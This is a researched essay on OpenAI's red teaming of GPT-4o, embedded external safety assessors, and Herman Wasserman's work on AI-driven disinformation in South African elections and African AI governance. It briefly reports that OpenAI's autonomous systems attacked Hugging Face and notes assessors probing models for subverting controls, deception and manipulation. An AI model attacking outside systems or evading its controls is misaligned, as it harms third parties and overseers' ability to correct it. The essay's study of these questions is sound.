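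OpenAI funded the *Uhura* datasets and three of the paper's authors worked there, though the results are not very favorable to the company. Across six African languages, with Zulu added, GPT-4o averaged 58.1% on TruthfulQA, against 80.4% in English. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 69.3% in the African languages and 82.5% in English, so the gap had shrunk considerably by the end of 2024.

### What red teaming can establish

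Red teaming can show that a fault exists, but it is much worse at showing how often the fault occurs or that no others remain. Ahmad and colleagues accept that findings go out of date as a model changes. They also say that OpenAI's own teams generally choose the initial areas to test, and that outside experts then refine or widen the list.

Critics object that this leaves too much in the company's hands. Aviv Ovadya, who had tested GPT-4, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that such testing had to go further. Weedon (2025), writing about a later OpenAI contest in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, asked who decides which risks deserve attention and whether the findings change anything. The contest, which had a $500,000 prize fund, sought new kinds of vulnerability and gave little emphasis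 to familiar harms such as misinformation. She argued that outsiders cannot tell real safety work from "accountability theater" without more detail on how findings affect decisions.

Most of the testers who spoke to Sherwood News were more positive. They thought OpenAI took safety seriously and made changes in response to their feedback, although one described the staff in charge as "very busy people trying to do infinite work". Ahmad and colleagues add that outside experts bring knowledge of regional politics and culture. For example, a tester who remembered the Bell Pottinger affair might ask a model for posts accusing reporters of serving "white monopoly capital". A reviewer in California could easily mistake these posts for ordinary political comment.

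In GPT-4o's case, the main weakness was probably OpenAI's control over what happened after the testing, more than its control over the list of topics. It asked testers to explore freely, and misinformation was among the subjects they covered. But the published finding on misinformation is one short paragraph that names no country, language or false story, so readers cannot tell whether anyone's knowledge of Africa affected the result. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, call for outsiders to set thresholds and for a way to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers discover.

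### Outside testing by late 2026

Since GPT-4o, OpenAI has turned to specialist organisations for much of its outside testing. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside laboratories running their own evaluations, reviewers checking the company's methods, and experts trying models on tasks from their own fields. These assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

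In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". He did so after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. The GPT-4o testers had seen early versions, but Apollo also wants evaluators to examine a company's procedures and internal use of its models.

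Later that month OpenAI published its priorities for such work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to check its "safety cases", the structured arguments that it is managing a given risk adequately. Developers would have time to fix faults before publication and could ask for redactions.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that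 remain internal, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more staff and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that their access fell short of Altman's pledge.

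The new arrangements address some of the criticism of red teaming, because assessors can see more and can disclose the limits placed on them. They also require different expertise. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Neither project is designed to study how people in Nairobi or Lagos would respond to a false story.

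## His views on generative AI, elections and AI governance

Wasserman treats generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) as a new strain on societies where many people already distrust the news. In March 2025 he gave a talk called "Deepfakes, Chatbots, and Disinformation". A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio recording that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. According to Stellenbosch University's *Prof Wasserman discuss information integrity at Thought Leader Event 2025* (2025), he described disinformation as a growing threat to democracies and called for regulation, investigative journalism, media literacy and academic research.

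In the overview chapter of LIRNEasia's 2026 volume, Wasserman, Meli Ncube and Ruhiya Seward expect synthetic content to harm public debate by making people less sure of what is real. Synthetic content also gives fact-checkers more work, when false stories already spread faster than corrections. Many fact-checking groups rely on foreign donors, and much of their American funding disappeared in 2025.

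The three authors also see AI as part of the answer, because it can help trace images, detect manipulation and find patterns in disinformation networks. They want such tools to be transparent and trained on data that reflects regional languages and culture. Without such data, the platforms' automated moderation often misses local idiom, so it removes harmless posts and leaves harmful ones up.

Their hopes for media literacy are modest. They recommend teaching children about AI and algorithms early, but they report a year-long study of 90 Sri Lankan children aged 11 to 14, who remembered how to make a strong password better than how to compare several sources. Teaching people to doubt can also make them cynical. In *From the Director's Desk*, his research centre's newsletter, Wasserman featured a study he and Madrid-Morales did of South African students, some of whom had become discerning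 about media and others deeply cynical. Cynicism is a particular problem with deepfakes, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can say that AI made it.

Ncube, Wasserman and Seward distrust both governments and companies as regulators. Officials in Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania have used vague "fake news" laws against journalists and activists, and by 2025 the big platforms were cutting back their own safeguards. They see a possible compromise in co-regulation, in which a government sets the framework and companies carry it out under independent oversight. They argue that laws should be narrow and subject to judicial review, and that civil society should help draft them.

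They also call for fair taxes on digital corporations and for "banning technologies that harm labour rights or democracy". The proposed ban is hard to reconcile with their warning about vague laws. They don't name any technology or say how to judge harm to democracy, so a government could use the same wording against encrypted messaging.

Support for journalism is the remedy that follows most directly from his theory about distrust of the press. He told the University of Cape Town in 2022 that journalism "must be supported as a public good", provided it stays ethical and trustworthy. The 2026 chapter also argues for support because advertising money has moved from newsrooms to the platforms.

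### The Centre for Information Integrity in Africa

Wasserman pursues these aims through the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa (CINIA), which was new when he gave the March 2025 talk. Stellenbosch University's *First-of-its-kind summit hosted by SU’s Centre for Information Integrity in Africa* (2025) describes the centre's first large event, a summit on 23 and 24 July 2025. More than 40 people attended, including fact-checkers, researchers, journalists, and representatives of Meta, South Africa's Electoral Commission and the government's communications department. They discussed AI, cyber security, investigative journalism and online hate, and looked for gaps in the research.

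That month the newsletter also covered a Johannesburg High Court order for Meta to remove accounts posting child sexual abuse material. CINIA interviewed Emma Sadleir, whose company had brought the case, about holding technology firms accountable. The centre invites Meta to its meetings while publicising legal action against it. The invitations may give researchers a hearing inside the company, but the relationship will need scrutiny if Meta ever provides data or money.

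Canada's IDRC then gave CINIA more than R20 million, according to Stellenbosch University's *Grant of over R20 million for CINIA* (2026). That is over a million US dollars, several times the grant for the earlier mapping project. The three-year project began in January 2026 and has partners in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It covers disinformation, media literacy, gender-based violence that uses technology, and the responsible use of generative AI. In the column announcing the grant, Wasserman complained that researchers and practitioners often work in isolation, and said the partners would "demand greater responsibility from major technology platforms".

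The partners spent a week in Stellenbosch planning a research agenda. According to Stellenbosch University's *CINIA convenes IDRC partner’s summit* (2026), CINIA draws research themes from the discussions, partner organisations propose projects under them, and CINIA helps to fund and publicise the work. Wasserman said the ultimate aims were "deepening knowledge and making an impact on policy". Letting partners choose their projects suits his emphasis on local conditions, but it could make the results hard to compare.

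CINIA also does its own investigations. Its researchers worked with the social media analysts Murmur Intelligence and the Polish journalist Tadeusz Michrowski to examine Visegrád24, a Central European news aggregator that spreads the false story of a "white genocide" in South Africa. They reported that Polish state funds supported it and American tax breaks protected it. An operation with money, an audience and ties to local commentators can spread a story like this without AI.

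### Encrypted messaging

Much political talk in Africa happens on WhatsApp, where outsiders cannot easily see it. Wasserman and Sahana Udupa, of the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, edited *WhatsApp in the World* (2025), a collection of field studies from several countries. They argue that the app's core features amplify both disinformation and free speech. Udupa said at the book's launch that encrypted messaging is "full of contradictions".

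With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read its messages, so the company can't scan them for known falsehoods or attach warnings, as it can with public Facebook posts. A fact-checker sees a rumour only if a member of the group passes it on, and can't reach everyone who received it. A forwarded message also comes from someone the reader knows, who often wants to warn others, as Wasserman's students described.

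Encryption also protects journalists and government critics. India has pressed messaging services to reveal where viral messages originated, and Ncube, Wasserman and Seward warn that such rules can undermine privacy and free expression. Wasserman also co-wrote a 2025 policy paper on encrypted messaging. If encryption stays intact, correction has to come mainly from trusted members of the chat group, which makes literacy and credible local journalism more important. This kind of correction is slow, and an election authority cannot organise it in the last week of a campaign.

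### The 2024 election

The best evidence on WhatsApp comes from South Africa's general election of May 2024. *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025) analysed 22,384 messages from 6,283 users in 47 politically active groups, using an AI tool, MyFactChecker, to assess sentiment and verify claims. Of the disinformation, 41% relied on fear, 32% appealed to identity and 27% imitated credible journalism. False stories spread through emotion and trust between members, and people often dismissed corrections as propaganda or foreign interference.

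These findings support Wasserman's argument that facts alone will not defeat a false story. They are weaker evidence about AI. Gondwe identifies deepfakes as one of the things that helped false narratives spread, but the percentages describe how messages appealed to people, not how they were made. One would also expect members of politically active groups to reject inconvenient corrections. Parents' or church groups might behave differently.

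In one well-known case, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, a daughter of Jacob Zuma and a leading figure in his new uMkhonto weSizwe party, shared a fake video of Donald Trump. Many South African users of X said it was inauthentic, though Zuma-Sambudla did not say so, according to *Disinformation, governance and the South African election*, by the Institute for Security Studies, a research organisation based in Pretoria.

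In a separate study of the election, the institute found that professional journalism had defended against disinformation campaigns. The Institute for Security Studies' *AI and Africa's 'counterfeit' journalists* reports this finding along with a senior editor's warning that some of her young reporters had struggled to understand their role in a democracy. The finding favours Wasserman's remedy of supporting journalism, but it also complicates his diagnosis, since a press that most people distrusted could hardly have protected them.

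The people who make disinformation seem to think journalism still influences people. More than a quarter of the disinformation in Gondwe's groups copied its style. The institute describes how the Israeli firm Percepto International invented a French-Ghanaian investigative reporter, with her own website and social media profile, to place smears in African media. Al Jazeera found pro-Russian articles in at least 12 African countries credited to "ghost reporters" with the identities of dead people. Generative AI makes such reporters cheaper to invent, and each time one is exposed, readers have another reason to doubt real reporters.

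### The 2026 municipal elections

South Africa held local elections on 4 November 2026, with about 29.2 million registered voters. Wasserman had written in his newsletter that voters needed "factually correct information to exercise their right to vote". CINIA joined the Partnership on Information Integrity in Elections, a network for countering disinformation, educating voters and supporting journalism.

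Officials expected AI to make falsehoods more local. Mosotho Moepya, who chairs the Electoral Commission, predicted "ward-specific deceptions" in SAnews' *IEC flags generative AI and hyper-local disinformation as risk* (2026). Ramushwana (2026) reported in *IEC flags AI-driven disinformation ahead of municipal elections* that by March the commission had noticed false news posts, some apparently AI-generated.

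Shortly before the vote, the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, which monitors social media, reported finding AI-generated videos, posts and scorecards of the parties on Facebook, X and TikTok. Its researcher Tom Gshlain told a media briefing that making anyone appear to say anything could cost less than a mobile data bundle. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*, also reports his example of a fake Nelson Mandela advising people not to vote for the African National Congress. Gshlain's evidence shows that the material existed and was cheap to make, but not that it changed votes.

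Complaints from the public suggest that older methods were still important. The reporting service Real411 received 184 complaints in August, 60% of them about elections, according to Moxii Africa's *Electoral stakeholders target online disinformation ahead of local government elections*. Common themes were secret deals between parties, fake job advertisements from the commission, and unproven accusations of corruption. Some posts mixed fair criticism with speculation. People can write such posts without AI, though AI may produce them faster.

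By 6 November, about 700 items had been reported and the commission had become a major target of disinformation, according to *IEC emerges as major disinformation target as vote counting continues* by the media monitoring group Moxii Africa. The group's William Bird argued in another article that the real threat was a genuine video with a false story attached. A detector that looks for signs of AI would pass such a video as authentic.

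Complaint figures are a poor guide to how much disinformation circulated. DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa’s 2024 elections* (2024) records that complaints to Real411 rose roughly sixfold during the 2024 election period, after its operator had invited voters to submit them. A total of 700 reports could reflect a fairly clean campaign or one with a great many private messages that nobody reported.

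The attacks on the commission fit Wasserman's theory better than they fit an explanation based on technology. *‘We’re always behind’* (Heard, 2026), an interview for CINIA's Election Watch series, cites a survey that put trust in the commission at 32% nationally and 20% in the province of KwaZulu-Natal. Victor Shale, the commission's deputy chief executive, said in the interview that political leaders had systematically discredited it in 2024 and that this had eroded trust. As in the three-country survey, cause and effect are hard to separate.

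Adivhaho Ramaite of the Institute for Security Studies reports in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) that voters have also become less confident of recognising fake news, with the share who felt confident falling from 62% in 2023 to 52% in 2025/26. Some of that drop could be healthy realism about better fakes. It is more worrying that only 18% said they regularly checked election information before liking or sharing it. Television was still the leading source of voting information, with 71% relying on it, but reliance on social media had grown from 8% in 2021 to 23%. Writing in September, Ramaite noted that South Africa had not yet had a major election crisis involving deepfakes.

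The commission's new Disinformation Code required parties and candidates to label AI-generated material and to correct false statements within 36 hours. It also allowed satire and parody within the limits of protected speech, according to the South African Government's *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026). That exemption matters to anyone who, like Wasserman, regards some false stories as political comment. But a labelling rule will mostly bind people who are willing to follow it. Shale had said in May that parties could get round the law by secretly paying influencers, and that the commission could not force platforms to disclose the payments.

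### Automated campaigns

Wasserman's fears about scale would be more pressing if AI systems could run whole campaigns by themselves. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) examine that possibility for Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. They define a swarm as many AI agents that maintain lasting false identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond. They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale.

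They expect mixed operations first, with people providing the strategy, local knowledge and credibility, and AI used for volume, translation and variation. This has partly begun. In one state-backed campaign they cite, the use of AI coincided with an increase in the number of articles produced, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. A lack of evidence is also less reassuring in closed groups, where even crude operations are hard to observe.

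Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used news source across 38 African countries. This limits how many people a swarm can reach directly. But those online include many journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that they could spread a false online consensus through radio talk shows and conversation. An online correction might not reach the same audiences. This route is plausible, but they present it as a risk to prepare for, not something they have measured.

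### African participation in AI governance

Wasserman's case for African participation is mostly about platforms. He writes with Ncube and Seward that foreign companies set the rules and payment systems while people in Africa live with the results, which some scholars call digital colonialism. The companies spend little on moderation in African languages. The three conclude from this that countries can't simply import regulation, and that the research behind regulation should come from the regions concerned.

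Their clearest demand about AI itself is the one about training data. They propose no body to oversee developers and no rules for testing models, even though Wasserman had been one of GPT-4o's outside testers. He appears to have said nothing publicly about AI alignment, the problem of making systems pursue the goals people intend, or about catastrophic risks from AI.

The regional agreement they discuss is the Praia Declaration on Information Integrity, which 14 West African ministers signed in September 2025. It combines commitments on platform governance with protection for free expression and access to information. Research by contributors to the LIRNEasia volume informed the text, and Research ICT Africa advised on the accompanying policy framework under a UNESCO contract. Wasserman wants his network to have this kind of policy influence, but the signatures do not show that governments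 will restrain themselves. The same chapter describes African governments shutting down the internet around elections.

The African Union adopted a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2024. The Institute for Security Studies (ISS) cites the strategy as a sign that African leaders welcome the benefits of AI, but sees little urgency to understand the risks. In March 2025 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked its special rapporteur on free expression to develop guidelines for information integrity online. The commission also wanted civil society groups, regulators and African technology companies to monitor online platforms together, according to the ISS's *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*.

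The institute shares Wasserman's doubts about copying foreign rules. It argues that African countries perhaps should not reproduce the European Union's AI Act, because many lack the necessary data and capacity, and because access to technology is unequal. Wasserman and his co-authors are a little more open to European models and expect the EU's code of practice on disinformation to inform African debates about co-regulation.

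Research ICT Africa wants technology companies to give African researchers the same access to online data that researchers in the global North receive. The organisation says the risks will be hard to measure without it. Such access could help researchers study public posts on Facebook or TikTok, but it would not give them access to the private WhatsApp groups that Gondwe studied.
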